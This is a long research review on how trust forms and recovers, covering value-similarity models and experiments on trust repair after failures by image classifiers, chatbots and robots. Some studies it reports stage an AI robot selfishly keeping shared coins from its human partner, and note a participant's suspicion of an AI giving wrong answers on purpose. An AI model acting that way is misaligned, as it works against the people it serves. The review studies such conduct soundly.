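In 1995 Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich proposed that people trust those who seem to share their values on the matter at hand, an idea known as salient value similarity. Only the values a person has in mind at the time count as salient. Someone thinking about a planned nuclear waste site may care most about her children's safety and trust an agency that seems to put safety first. If the debate turns to jobs, she may decide the same agency has the wrong priorities, even though it hasn't changed.

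Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. They tested a model in which shared values lead people to trust those responsible for a technology, and this trust makes its benefits seem larger and its risks smaller. The students' answers fitted the model very well. But Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, note that some researchers think trust has little or no relation to how risky people think something is.

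The link between shared values and trust can look very strong in surveys. *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) reports that Earle and Cvetkovich found correlations of 0.66 and 0.68 between people's trust in a nuclear waste agency and how similar they thought its values were to their own. But part of this may come from the wording of the questions. The similarity questionnaire asks whether the agency "acts as I would" and "supports my views" as well as whether it shares the respondent's values. Saying that an agency acts as you would is close to saying that you trust it.

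### Two routes to cooperation

Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model*, added performance to the theory. Their model, later called the trust, confidence and cooperation model, has two routes:

- People judge whether the other party's values resemble their own. If so, they expect it to act as they would, which the model calls trust.
- People look at how well the other party has performed in the past. A good record gives them what the model calls confidence.

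Trust and confidence both make people more willing to cooperate, for example by following an expert's advice or accepting a phone mast near their home. In the model, "trust" has a narrower meaning than in most research on trust repair, and "confidence" is close to what Baier calls reliance.

The two routes are partly connected, because in the model perceived values can affect how people interpret performance. Suppose a phone company publishes ten years of measurements showing that its masts stayed below the legal limit for radiation. A resident who thinks the company cares about her health will probably accept the figures, while one who thinks it cares only about profit may suspect that it chose places where the readings would be low. Twyman and colleagues explain that Siegrist and his co-authors included this effect because research on first impressions had found that information about morality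 tends to outweigh information about performance.

Trust repair depends on how much values and performance each affect trust, and on how strongly perceived values change the effect of performance. If the two effects simply add up, a good enough record can make up for a perceived difference in values. If people dismiss good performance by anyone whose values they reject, as Sitkin and Roth's followers suggest, no record will be good enough.

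Siegrist and colleagues tested the model by asking 1,313 randomly sampled Swiss citizens about the risks of electromagnetic fields. After minor modifications, the model fit the answers very well, and both trust and confidence affected cooperation. But Twyman and colleagues report that past performance had only a weak link to confidence, while trust affected confidence directly. Siegrist and his co-authors explained that respondents knew too little about electromagnetic fields to judge anyone's record, so they relied on their view of motives instead.

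Earle and Siegrist tested this explanation in 2006 by asking about one familiar and one unfamiliar risk. As it predicts, past performance was more strongly linked to confidence for the familiar risk. For the unfamiliar risk, confidence was only weakly linked to cooperation, a different anomaly from the Swiss one. The explanation is plausible, but these results only partly support it. If it is right, performance should count for more among people who can tell good performance from bad. An accountant could judge a colleague by her tax returns, but a client may have to judge her by whether she seems honest. This is presumably why Siegrist (2019), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, argues that researchers should ask which form of trust people rely on in a given situation, not only whether trust matters.

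### Accurate advisers and like-minded advisers

Surveys cannot easily separate values from performance, because people who like an organisation tend to think well of both. Twyman and colleagues therefore varied the two independently in an experiment. They asked 152 students at University College London whether they agreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". The students then estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, mining and taking heroin, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation.

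The students saw a photograph of a representative of each organisation, with a short text. One representative had answered all five statements as the student had, and the other had given the opposite answers. One organisation's advice was typically within about 5 per cent of the true figure and the other's within about 20 per cent. For half of the students, the more accurate adviser was also the like-minded one. The students learned the true figure after each of the first 16 estimates but not after the last 16.

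The researchers measured stated trust with rating scales at the end, and revealed trust by how close each of the last 16 estimates was to each adviser's figure. On both measures, 0.5 means equal trust in the two advisers, and a higher score means more trust in the better one.

| More accurate adviser | Stated trust | Revealed trust |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Consumer organisation | 0.55 | 0.58 |

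Students trusted the more accurate adviser more, and also the like-minded one. The reported means and test statistics imply that switching which adviser was accurate moved the score by about 0.15, while switching which was like-minded moved it by about 0.06. Accuracy therefore mattered more in this experiment, but the gap depends on how far the researchers varied each factor. Five general statements are a mild test of shared values, while a fourfold difference in error is large. A better comparison would measure how much accuracy people will give up to get advice from somebody like-minded.

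Students also gave accuracy less weight than they should have. If the two advisers' errors were independent, a student who wanted only to be right should have given the better adviser about 94 per cent of the weight (the best weights are proportional to 1/5² and 1/20²). A revealed-trust score of 0.6 corresponds to about 60 per cent. The advisers' views on money influenced the estimates even though those views had no bearing on the accuracy of their figures.

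Twyman and colleagues found no sign of the filter, as accuracy had about the same effect whether or not the adviser was like-minded. This fits the view that a good record can make up for different values. But the students had seen the true figures, which left little room for interpretation, while the resident who suspects the phone company of measuring in convenient places has no such figures. The experiment also had only 152 students, so it could have missed a modest interaction between accuracy and shared values.

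Revealed trust separated the good adviser from the poor one better than stated trust did. Perhaps people follow a good record partly by intuition and cannot fully report how it influences them. Or the ratings may have been a poorer measure, since there were only five for each adviser and they relied on memory. Either way, questionnaires, which supply most of the evidence on values, may understate how much performance affects what people do.

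### Sanctions on Hungary and the price of electricity

Schafheitle, Weibel and colleagues (2020), in *The Road to Trust*, found the opposite ranking when they studied trust in the European Commission, the European Union's executive. In early 2013 they gave 256 Germans three short stories each about a citizen called Mr Maier. The stories varied four things at random:

- **Shared values:** Mr Maier, who puts freedom of expression above everything else, sees Hungarian security forces violently break up a peaceful demonstration. The Commission either pushes for severe sanctions or does nothing.
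- **Performance:** thanks to the Commission, he can choose an electricity supplier from anywhere in Europe, or he can choose only among four big German ones.
- **Visible responsibility:** the meat in his supermarket either carries a Commission quality seal or meets European standards without showing it.
- **Participation:** he either gains the right to vote for the Commission's president or does not.

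Respondents rated their trust in the Commission on a five-point scale. They also said what share of their taxes they would send to it instead of to their own government. The researchers treated sending taxes to the Commission as a risk that people might take if they trusted it.

| What the story added | Change in trust (five-point scale) | Change in taxes directed to the Commission (four-point scale) |
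|---|---|---|
| Shared values | +0.53 | +0.32 |
| Good performance | +0.21 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Visible responsibility | +0.29 | +0.15 |
| Right to vote | +0.07 (not significant) | +0.19 |

Shared values affected trust about two and a half times as much as performance did. Their effect on willingness to pay taxes nearly disappeared once the researchers took trust into account, which suggests that shared values made people readier to pay by making them trust the Commission more. The right to vote made people readier to pay without increasing their trust in the Commission. Control over an institution may make it safer for citizens to deal with it even if they don't especially trust it, as a contract does for firms.

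The numbers make the comparison between values and performance look clearer than it is. A government crushing a demonstration is far more serious than a limited choice of electricity suppliers, and people might have reacted more strongly to it whichever factor it represented. The Commission also imposes sanctions as part of its work, so a respondent could have read inaction as weakness rather than a sign of different values. The quality seal is arguably evidence of performance too, since it shows shoppers that the Commission keeps their food safe. The two effects on trust add up to 0.50, nearly as much as the effect of shared values.

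The stories also assigned the values to Mr Maier, and the researchers compared the Commission's conduct with his values rather than the respondents' own. A respondent who thought that the European Union should stay out of Hungary's affairs would still have counted as seeing an example of shared values. The sample was younger, more left-wing and better educated than Germans in general, so most respondents may well have agreed with Mr Maier.

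Respondents barely distinguished between the Commission's competence and its good intentions. Ratings of the two correlated at 0.93, and Schafheitle and colleagues merged them into a single scale. This fits poorly with the model's two routes, although people may distinguish the two better when they know an institution more closely. In *Trust and Confidence* (2010), Siegrist himself wrote that the two concepts are difficult to distinguish in research.

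### Morality against competence

In the doctoral dissertation *I'd rather call you dumb than shady, or wouldn't I?*, Graczyk (2025) compared trust in people's morality with trust in their competence. Morality here means fairness to a partner, which combines benevolence and integrity, so the results do not concern shared values in the strict sense. In the first study, 316 students each played two games with an anonymous partner, and in both they could keep €5 or pass it on. Students who passed it on got €7.50 back in the trust game if the partner chose to split the enlarged sum, and in the competence game if the partner had answered at least five of ten general-knowledge questions correctly.

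| | Trust game | Competence game |
|---|---|---|
| Partners who proved trustworthy or competent | 69% | 79% |
| Partners students expected to do so | 48% | 63% |
| Students who passed the money on | 69% | 59% |

Students rated their partners' morality lower than their competence, yet took more risks on morality. In the studies and conditions that compared the two, 68.5 per cent of participants trusted a stranger's morality and 47.2 per cent a stranger's competence. Graczyk attributes this to people feeling that they should not openly question a stranger's character, a feeling that is much weaker about ability. The higher rate of trust in morality does not show that morality counts for more. In the first study, decisions followed expectations more closely in the competence game. The odds of passing the money rose by about 6 per cent for each extra percentage point of expected competence, and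 by about 4 per cent for each point of expected trustworthiness.

Morality did matter more when Graczyk asked for an overall impression of the partner. On a seven-point scale, partners who shared the money were rated 6.16 and those who kept it 2.77, a gap of 3.39 points. Partners who passed an intelligence test were rated 5.11 and those who failed 4.18, a gap of less than one point. People who learned how fair a partner had been also drew conclusions about the partner's competence (a correlation of 0.60), but people who learned how competent a partner was concluded almost nothing about the partner's morality (0.11). The first correlation is consistent with perceived morality affecting judgments of competence.

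The second seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' pilot study, in which an accusation of ignorance sharply lowered ratings of an accountant's integrity. The results may differ because an accountant has a duty to know the tax code, while nobody has a duty to do well in an intelligence test.

Graczyk's participants also thought that sharing the money revealed more about a partner's character than keeping it did, which qualifies the idea that bad acts reveal more about a person's honesty than good ones. He suggests that keeping a small sum is too mild an offence to show the usual pattern, and cites research in which people inferred a great deal about someone's morality from their fleeing the scene of an accident, but not from their jumping a queue. Good conduct may therefore outweigh a minor lapse much sooner than it outweighs fraud.

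These games test morality and competence one at a time. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *When does competence matter*, studied decisions that depend on both. As Graczyk describes their results, people paid little attention to a partner's competence if the partner had behaved immorally, but a lot if the partner had behaved well. Twyman and colleagues failed to find this interaction.

The two results may be compatible, because in one case the partner could take advantage of the participant and in the other the advisers had nothing to gain. When a good outcome requires a partner who is both able and willing to help, its probability is:

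P(good outcome) = P(able) × P(willing)

Suppose training raises the chance that a partner can do the job from 50 to 90 per cent. If there is a 90 per cent chance that he will then share the proceeds, the training raises the chance that he does both by 36 percentage points. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that he will share, it raises it by 4 points. People can therefore have sound practical reasons to ignore a dishonest partner's competence, even if his dishonesty doesn't make them judge his performance more harshly.

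The same formula explains why safeguards might help. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assurance from the situation may substitute for good character when people decide whether someone's competence is useful to them. If a contract forces the partner to share, his skill matters again, whatever his principles and whether or not the two hold the same values.

### Whether people agree first and see shared values afterwards

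Another weakness of the survey evidence is that people may see shared values in anyone who takes their side. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2006), in *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality*, examined this with three British datasets on genetically modified food. They found that people's own attitudes to the food, together with the attitudes they thought another party held, predicted how similar they thought that party's values were to their own. An opponent of modified crops who believes that the regulator favours them will say that its values differ from hers, and may also say that she distrusts it and that the crops are dangerous. All three answers could express the same dislike of modified food, in which case the correlation between shared values and trust would not show that one causes the other.

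Poortinga and Pidgeon do not reject the theory altogether. In the causal model they tested, perceived similarity still came before other important judgments about trust. A defender of the theory could add that having similar values about modified food largely means agreeing about it. But then "shared values" means little more than "agrees with me", and a regulator would have to change its position on the crops to win over its opponents, since announcing that it cares about safety and the environment would hardly persuade them. Poortinga and Pidgeon doubt that detailed models of such closely related judgments are useful.

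Experiments can answer part of this objection. The students in Twyman and colleagues' study gave their own opinions before they met the advisers, and the researchers then decided which adviser would share those opinions. The difference in trust can't have come from the students' prior attitudes to either organisation, so a display of similar values can raise trust. However, the correlation between perceived similarity and stated trust in this experiment was only 0.25 to 0.30, less than half of what Earle and Cvetkovich had found for the nuclear waste agency. Twyman and colleagues suggest that the wider range of hazards may explain the gap. Strong feelings about nuclear waste may instead have inflated the earlier figures.

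*How Values Guide Trust* (2025) reports a more recent experiment on trust in scientific authorities that manage technological risks. It found that people's own value orientations moderated how trust formed, meaning that an effect differed between people with different values. This fits the idea that people judge an authority partly by how well its values match their own. But people already hold both these values and opinions about science, so a difference between groups with different values does not rule out Poortinga and Pidgeon's explanation. Researchers have to vary the authority's values at random to rule it out.

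Even random assignment doesn't separate shared values from liking, since people tend to like those who agree with them. Twyman and colleagues also varied whether the adviser's photograph matched the student's sex and age group, and students trusted physically similar advisers more. The researchers had expected this because people of the same sex and age often have similar attitudes to risk. But the students had already read what each adviser believed, so they had less need to guess it from a photograph. They may have just liked people who resembled them. One could test this with a charming adviser who disagrees with the participant and a rude one who agrees.

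None of these studies followed people's trust after somebody had broken it, which makes the results hard to apply to trust repair. The less accurate adviser was less accurate throughout, and the players in Graczyk's games met only once. A breach may change how much values and performance each count, since it gives people a specific reason to doubt either the other party's skill or its principles. To find out, researchers would have to measure perceived values, perceived performance and trust several times in the same people, before a breach and during the recovery. They might find, for example, that residents start to think a chemical company shares their values only after several years without a leak. In that case, the company's performance would have restored the belief in shared values, and it would make little sense to ask which of the two had counted for more.

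## Whether people trust an AI system again once its accuracy recovers

People who live near a chemical plant may worry about its managers' values as well as leaks, but with a machine, people usually start by asking whether it works. An image classifier, a program that names what is in a picture, has no profits to protect and no reason to cheat. If a good record can rebuild trust in anything, it should rebuild trust in a machine like this.

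Performance seems to matter most for trust in robots. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) lists the correlations with trust from Hancock and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis of experiments and surveys, *Evolving Trust in Robots*. A robot's performance had the strongest correlation, at 0.60, followed by its other attributes, such as transparency, at 0.45. Features of the user, the team and the task had correlations between 0.17 and 0.27.

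This list has no separate category for values, so it can't show that performance matters more than values. It also predates the chatbots that most people now think of as AI. Even if people trust reliable robots more than unreliable ones, they may not trust a robot that used to be unreliable as much as one that has always worked.

### A classifier that gets worse and then better

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, directly tested whether trust recovers. They recruited 300 people online and showed each person 30 pictures, each with an AI's answer to what it showed. Half of the participants saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were easy to name, such as a triangle or a horse. Others were of things few people could name, such as a markhor (a wild goat) or a "pyrangle", a shape the researchers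 had invented. Participants said whether they thought each answer was accurate, but were never told whether it was.

The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control when it failed. It was right 80 per cent of the time in the first ten trials, 20 per cent in the next ten and 80 per cent in the last ten. Participants rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale after each set of ten. Before the last set, four groups saw a message from the AI apologising, denying responsibility, promising to do better, or announcing an update to its underlying model. A fifth group saw no message.

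Participants could tell whether the AI was right on nearly all the familiar shapes and about 90 per cent of the familiar animals, but on the unfamiliar ones they did no better than chance. So they used its answers on familiar items to judge whether to trust it on unfamiliar ones. The odds that they would accept its answer on an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just named a familiar one correctly.

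While the AI was less accurate, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. When accuracy returned to 80 per cent, participants who had seen no message regained only part of their trust. Those who had read about an update ended with higher average trust than participants reported at the start, although the AI was equally accurate for everyone. After adjusting for earlier trust, the paper's comparisons imply the following differences from the group with no message.

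| Message before the last ten trials | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Apology | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Promise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Denial | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The announcement added about 0.7 points of trust, as much as participants had lost during the bad run. The apology worked significantly better than the denial, but the paper reports no significant advantage over saying nothing. In Kim and colleagues' study, denial had worked well for a job applicant facing an unproven charge of dishonesty. In the AI study, participants had watched the AI get ordinary shapes and animals wrong, and some thought the denial was deceptive.

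The trust that recovered in this experiment may be less than trust in a person. Pareek and colleagues define trust as an attitude that an agent will achieve a person's goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This definition leaves out the agent's motives, so it also covers much of what Baier would call reliance.

### Why an announcement can do more than better answers

Some partial recovery is what one would expect from a sensible user who remembers the failures. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard rule for how someone should revise her estimate of an AI's accuracy:

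New estimate = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is her initial estimate, which she gives as much weight as S observed answers. She has since seen c correct answers and f wrong ones.

Suppose a user can check every answer and initially estimates the system's accuracy at 70 per cent, giving that estimate the same weight as ten checked answers. After ten answers at 80 per cent accuracy, her estimate is 75 per cent. A bad run then lowers it to 57 per cent, and ten more answers at 80 per cent accuracy raise it only to about 63 per cent, roughly a third of the way back. She would need about 110 answers at 80 per cent accuracy after the bad run to return to 75 per cent.

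Suppose she learns that the developer has replaced the model. The old answers may be weak evidence about the new model, so she can return to her initial estimate of 70 per cent. Ten good answers then bring her back to 75 per cent. She can discount the bad run because she knows the model was replaced. Better answers alone would not justify doing so unless she had some other reason to think the AI had changed.

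This fits Tomlinson and colleagues' account, in which trust returns when people believe the cause of a breach is gone. If the cause is a faulty model, an update could remove it, but a promise leaves the same model in place. One participant distrusted the promise because they assumed the AI had already been doing its best.

However, the calculation explains only why trust returned to its original level, not why it rose higher. Perhaps participants expected the new model to be better than the old one had ever been, or were reassured that somebody was maintaining the system. One participant said the update made them less suspicious that the AI, which named shapes, was giving wrong answers on purpose. If others felt the same, the announcement may have improved their view of the AI's intentions as well as its accuracy.

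Accuracy rose in every group, so the experiment doesn't show whether an announcement would restore trust without any improvement. It may well do so for a while. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept their trust even when an update made a system perform worse. If so, a developer could win back trust with an update that doesn't improve the system, especially among people who can't check the answers.

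### Whether users can see the improvement

People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so it's hard for them to judge its reply. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with real language models in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and later reconsidered five of them after discussing each with an adviser for up to five minutes. In the main comparison, the researchers instructed the model to argue either always for the correct answer or always for the wrong one. Other participants had a model that was right half the time.

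When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them more often (48 per cent of the time) than the one that was always right (38 per cent). Jones and colleagues conclude that people need outside feedback to tell a good adviser from a bad one.

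Each model had the same kind of record throughout the early conversations, so the experiments did not test whether trust returns when accuracy improves. But they suggest that an improvement may not increase trust if users can't see it. A bad system can also keep its users' trust if they never find out that it was wrong, in which case there is no lost trust to restore.

Jones and colleagues also found that reliance on the models tended to start high and fall when people saw mistakes. A good record seems to have preserved people's initial trust more than it added to it. In their last experiment, participants followed language models more often than human advisers (83 versus 65 per cent), and a helpful record increased reliance on a model more than on a person. This supports the idea that the record view is more likely to hold for machines, at least when people know the record.

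Feedback doesn't always change how reliable people think an AI is. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Their estimate did not change in 67.3 per cent of trials.

When people changed their estimates, they changed them by nearly as much as the rule above recommends. The researchers measured this with a slope that equals 1 when people follow the rule exactly. The slope was 0.95 across only the trials in which people changed their estimates, and 0.49 across all the trials the researchers classified. The researchers warn that people who left an estimate unchanged may still have learned something, but rounded their answer or changed their mind too slightly to move the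 slider.

People were more likely to change their estimate when the AI's result surprised them. If the same is true after a breach, the first few correct answers should have the most effect, because a user who now expects failure will find them surprising. As her expectations rise, each success will surprise her less, so she might regain some trust quickly and the rest slowly or not at all. In a short experiment, this could look like partial recovery.

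People can learn when to trust an AI as well as how much to trust it. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that, over repeated trials, participants got better at using an AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right, even when that confidence was systematically misleading. A user of an updated chatbot might similarly come to trust it on some subjects and not others. A single rating of overall trust would not capture this, and researchers could conclude that her trust had not recovered when she had only become more selective.

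Trust can also rise simply as people use a system. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with a language model, and their trust in it rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, or about one point every nine turns. Their confidence in their own ability fell at almost the same rate, so the extra trust may partly reflect growing dependence. A study of recovery therefore needs a comparison group whose AI never fails. Pareek and colleagues did not have one, so it is hard to tell how much of the later rise in trust was repair. But familiarity can't explain the advantage of the update message, because every group used the AI for the same number of trials.

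### Robots that fail repeatedly

*Three strikes and you are out!* (2023), by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, examines what happens when a robot keeps making mistakes. According to Innovation Toronto, 240 participants worked with a robot, and the researchers tested whether apologies, denials, explanations and promises could repair trust. The University of Michigan reported that after three mistakes and three attempts at repair, none of these fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness.

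This experiment tested the effect of what the robot said more than the effect of better performance. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, point out that the robot kept failing, so trust may have had no time to recover before the next mistake. Each failure also gave participants a reason to disbelieve what the robot had told them after the previous one. Someone who holds the record view would expect trust to stay low in these conditions. The experiment can't show whether people would have trusted the robot again after, say, thirty tasks without a mistake.

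Esterwood told the University of Michigan that people may not give a robot the opportunity to do better, even when it has adapted after a mistake, and Robert added that they may work around it. Similarly, someone who has stopped using a chatbot will not see its answers improve. Announcing the improvement may matter partly because it persuades them to try the chatbot again and judge the new answers for themselves.

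Trust may recover slowly partly because people learn more from a machine's mistakes than from its successes. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Alhaji and colleagues in which trust in a robot rose gradually while it worked properly and fell by more after each mistake. One mistake can count heavily against a system if a good system would almost never make it, as when a classifier calls a rectangle a circle, though a single failure is usually weak evidence about skill.

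### Experiments in which trust partly returned

Webb and colleagues tracked trust during a 20-minute computer game in which 38 people fought fires alongside a robot. Halfway through, the robot refused to help with a fire for 30 seconds. It was rescuing someone else, but the players could not see this. Half the players were told only that it was busy, and the other half that it had to help someone leave the building. The robot then cooperated for the rest of the game. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 nine times.

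In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), a real four-legged robot fetched foam bricks for 30 students and, in a second task, reported how many bricks were left. In both tasks it succeeded once and then failed. After each failure it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each of these events, so they gave their ratings after the apology before seeing the robot perform any better.

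| Study | What followed the failure or refusal | Trust before | Trust just after | Trust later | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | No reason given, then cooperation | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Webb and colleagues | Reason given, then cooperation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |
| Naderi and colleagues, delivery | Apology only | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Naderi and colleagues, counting | Apology only | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

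The players who got no reason most closely match Pareek and colleagues' group with no message, and they too regained only part of their trust. An explanation made a large difference even though the robot behaved identically for both groups. The explanation came during the refusal but did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, so it seems to have worked by changing how players understood the robot's later cooperation. However, the robot refused to help rather than making an error, and people may react differently to a robot that appears to choose not to help.

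The evidence for near-complete recovery is weaker than the table suggests. Webb and colleagues also gave players a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.4 points among players who were given no reason and by 5.8 points among those who were given one. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two were almost the same size. Players who said at the end of the game that they trusted the robot about as much as before may still have thought less of it in other ways.

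After the robot apologised in Naderi and colleagues' experiment, students' ratings of its warmth recovered more than their ratings of its competence. Following the delivery task, warmth ratings returned to the high 70s, while ratings of competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that an accountant who apologised for ignorance seemed more honest but hardly more skilled. Naderi and colleagues showed all their students the apology, so their experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without it.

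Average trust was 74.2 after the robot's successful count, close to the 76.5 after its successful delivery. These averages don't show whether success restores trust after a failure, because the researchers varied the order of the tasks and the averages combine people who had already seen the robot fail with people who had not.

A third study, Guo's (2026) master's thesis *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, found that trust in a robot returned to its initial level after a mistake, but trust in a human did not. Participants built block structures with guidance from either a humanlike robot or a person working for the researcher. The guide made one mistake, then apologised, explained it and promised to do better. The robot had less trust to regain, because participants had trusted it less at the start and lost less trust in it after the mistake. Since every participant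 received the apology, explanation and promise, the result doesn't show that better performance alone would have been enough.

These experiments support Pareek and colleagues' finding that good behavior after a failure restores some trust but usually not all of it, and that giving people a reason for the failure or a sign of change can restore more. Both of the complete or nearly complete recoveries involved an explanation. The evidence is modest because the studies used small groups and different kinds of failure.

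### Reported trust and actual use

Participants in Pareek and colleagues' study spent a median of 14 minutes on it and were paid $4. They lost far less by misidentifying a markhor than a patient or a business might lose by following bad advice. People with more at stake might be slower to return to an AI that had failed them, or might check more carefully whether it had improved.

The update finding also concerns participants' reported trust. The researchers recorded whether people accepted each answer but compared the messages using the questionnaire. A higher rating may not mean that someone would accept more answers. Guo found a similar gap. Participants' beliefs about the robot and the human became more alike over time, but their willingness to rely on the two diverged again at the end.

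People can also be wrong about their own behaviour. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of how people deal with false statements by language models, some respondents said they checked everything a model wrote but also reported accepting its summaries uncritically. Continued use, in turn, can make people seem more trusting than they are. Some fires in Webb and colleagues' game required the robot's help, so players had to keep calling it whether they trusted it or not. An employee whose company provides only one AI system may be in the same position.

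These recovery experiments used simulated updates or none, and they did not follow people through weeks of ordinary use. The hallucination survey recommends studying how repeated use and software updates change trust over time. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) tested a chatbot that corrected its own mistake, but participants used it only once and saw one correction, so it is unclear whether corrections would keep working after repeated mistakes.

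Real updates can also have more mixed effects than the one in the experiment. An update may improve a chatbot's arithmetic but worsen its legal advice, giving two users of the same model good reason to change their trust in opposite directions. Announcing updates may also become less effective. If a company blames each failure on an old model and the new one fails too, users may come to treat "we have updated the model" as another promise to do better.

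A developer could test whether trust returns with accuracy by announcing a real improvement to some users and not to others, then recording for several months how often both groups use the system, check its answers and act on them. The study would need to include people who had already stopped using the system, since those who remain are likely to be the ones who trusted it most. It would also need to tell users when the system had been right. Otherwise it would measure the effect of the announcement rather than the effect of better answers on trust.

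## How people react when an AI system's breach looks like a choice, not an error

The image classifier in Pareek and colleagues' experiment could only name a picture correctly or incorrectly. Other machines have to weigh one goal against another, as when a navigation system picks a faster but more dangerous road. If the trip goes badly, the user may object to the system's priorities, and a more accurate map would not resolve that objection. But people might instead treat every bad outcome as a malfunction, because a machine has no greed or malice of its own.

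### Performance trust and moral trust

Malle and Ullman, who study trust between people and robots, think people judge machines on both performance and morality. Performance trust is the belief that a system is capable and reliable. Moral trust is the belief that it is honest, ethical and well-meaning, so it covers integrity and benevolence but not shared values.

In *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, Nagy (2023) used a questionnaire they developed, in which people rate from 1 to 7 how well words such as "skilled", "sincere" and "kind" describe a robot, or answer that the word does not apply. Without this option, someone who thinks a robot can't be kind would have to give it a low rating for "kind", which would look like moral distrust.

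Some researchers object to describing machines in moral terms. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) explains that Lee and See replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance, process and purpose when they wrote about automation. A machine can have a purpose without having intentions, because its designers gave it one. The paper keeps the older terms, partly to compare robots with humans.

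### Two breaches with the same cost

Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, designed a game in which a selfish robot and an incompetent one do equal damage, so that the size of the loss can't explain any difference in trust. A person and a robot search an area for targets. Red and pink targets each take 100 points from the team, but the points from pink targets go to the robot. A robot that picks red targets therefore looks bad at its job, while one that picks pink targets looks selfish.

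Paul Robinette, one of the designers, and his co-workers later ran a game of this kind. Nagy reports that people lost more performance trust in the incompetent robot and more moral trust in the selfish one, and that selfishness did more damage overall.

Nagy adapted their game for an online experiment in the United States, with 217 participants after exclusions. Each participant played seven rounds with Pepper, a robot they saw only as a picture. The participant and the robot searched separate parts of a maze for coins. Each then decided, without knowing the other's choice, whether to share their coins with the team or keep them. The game multiplied the two contributions, so the team scored only if both players had coins and shared them.

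Pepper proposed working as a team and shared its coins for three rounds. In the last four rounds, it either found no coins or found several and kept them. Either way, participants who shared their own coins in those rounds got nothing in return.

For 51 of the participants, Pepper sent no message after its breaches, which allowed Nagy to check the earlier results. They gave these average ratings:

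| Quality | Robot that found nothing | Robot that kept its coins |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.90 | 5.05 |
| Reliable | 3.61 | 3.26 |
| Ethical | 4.00 | 3.10 |
| Transparent | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Benevolent | 3.70 | 2.91 |
| Overall trust | 3.81 | 3.62 |

The differences in competence and the three moral qualities were statistically significant, so participants distinguished between a robot that couldn't help and one that chose not to. The difference in reliability was not significant, perhaps because a robot that keeps its coins every time is predictable.

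Unlike Robinette and his co-workers, Nagy found no significant difference in overall trust. The selfish robot's higher competence rating offset much of its loss on the moral scales. But averaging the ratings lets skill compensate for dishonesty, and people choosing a partner may not accept a dishonest one just because it is skilled.

Their decisions suggest that they were not. In the last round, 17 of the 28 participants with the selfish robot kept their own coins, compared with 5 of the 23 whose robot had found nothing. Nagy's test on these 51 people showed no significant difference, but the test was weak because it treated each round's percentage as a single observation and included four rounds in which the breach could not yet have affected anyone's choice. Across all 217 participants, the difference between the two kinds of breach was significant.

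If the robot kept behaving the same way, participants in both groups would earn nothing by sharing. Those who kept sharing with the incompetent robot presumably thought it might find some coins next time, while most of those with the selfish robot had stopped expecting it to share. This fits the diagnosticity model, in which one bad act reveals more about character than about skill.

### Apologies, denials and offers of compensation

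For the other participants, Pepper followed each breach with an apology, a denial, an explanation or an offer of compensation. The averages below include the group that got no message.

| Robot's message | Moral trust, found nothing | Moral trust, kept coins | Willingness to work with it again, found nothing | Willingness to work with it again, kept coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.86 | 3.09 | 4.00 | 2.62 |
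| Apology | 3.76 | 1.90 | 3.43 | 1.77 |
| Denial | 3.75 | 2.45 | 3.71 | 3.07 |
| Explanation | 3.83 | 2.80 | 2.92 | 2.64 |
| Offer of compensation | 4.68 | 2.46 | 5.05 | 2.84 |

Nagy and *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), which appears to report the same experiment, both conclude that compensation works best after both kinds of breach. However, the detailed comparisons in Nagy's thesis support a narrower claim. Offering compensation made people significantly more willing to work with the robot again than apologizing did, but not significantly more willing than saying nothing. After the selfish breach, average moral trust was lower with every message than with none, although Nagy found no significant differences in moral trust between individual messages.

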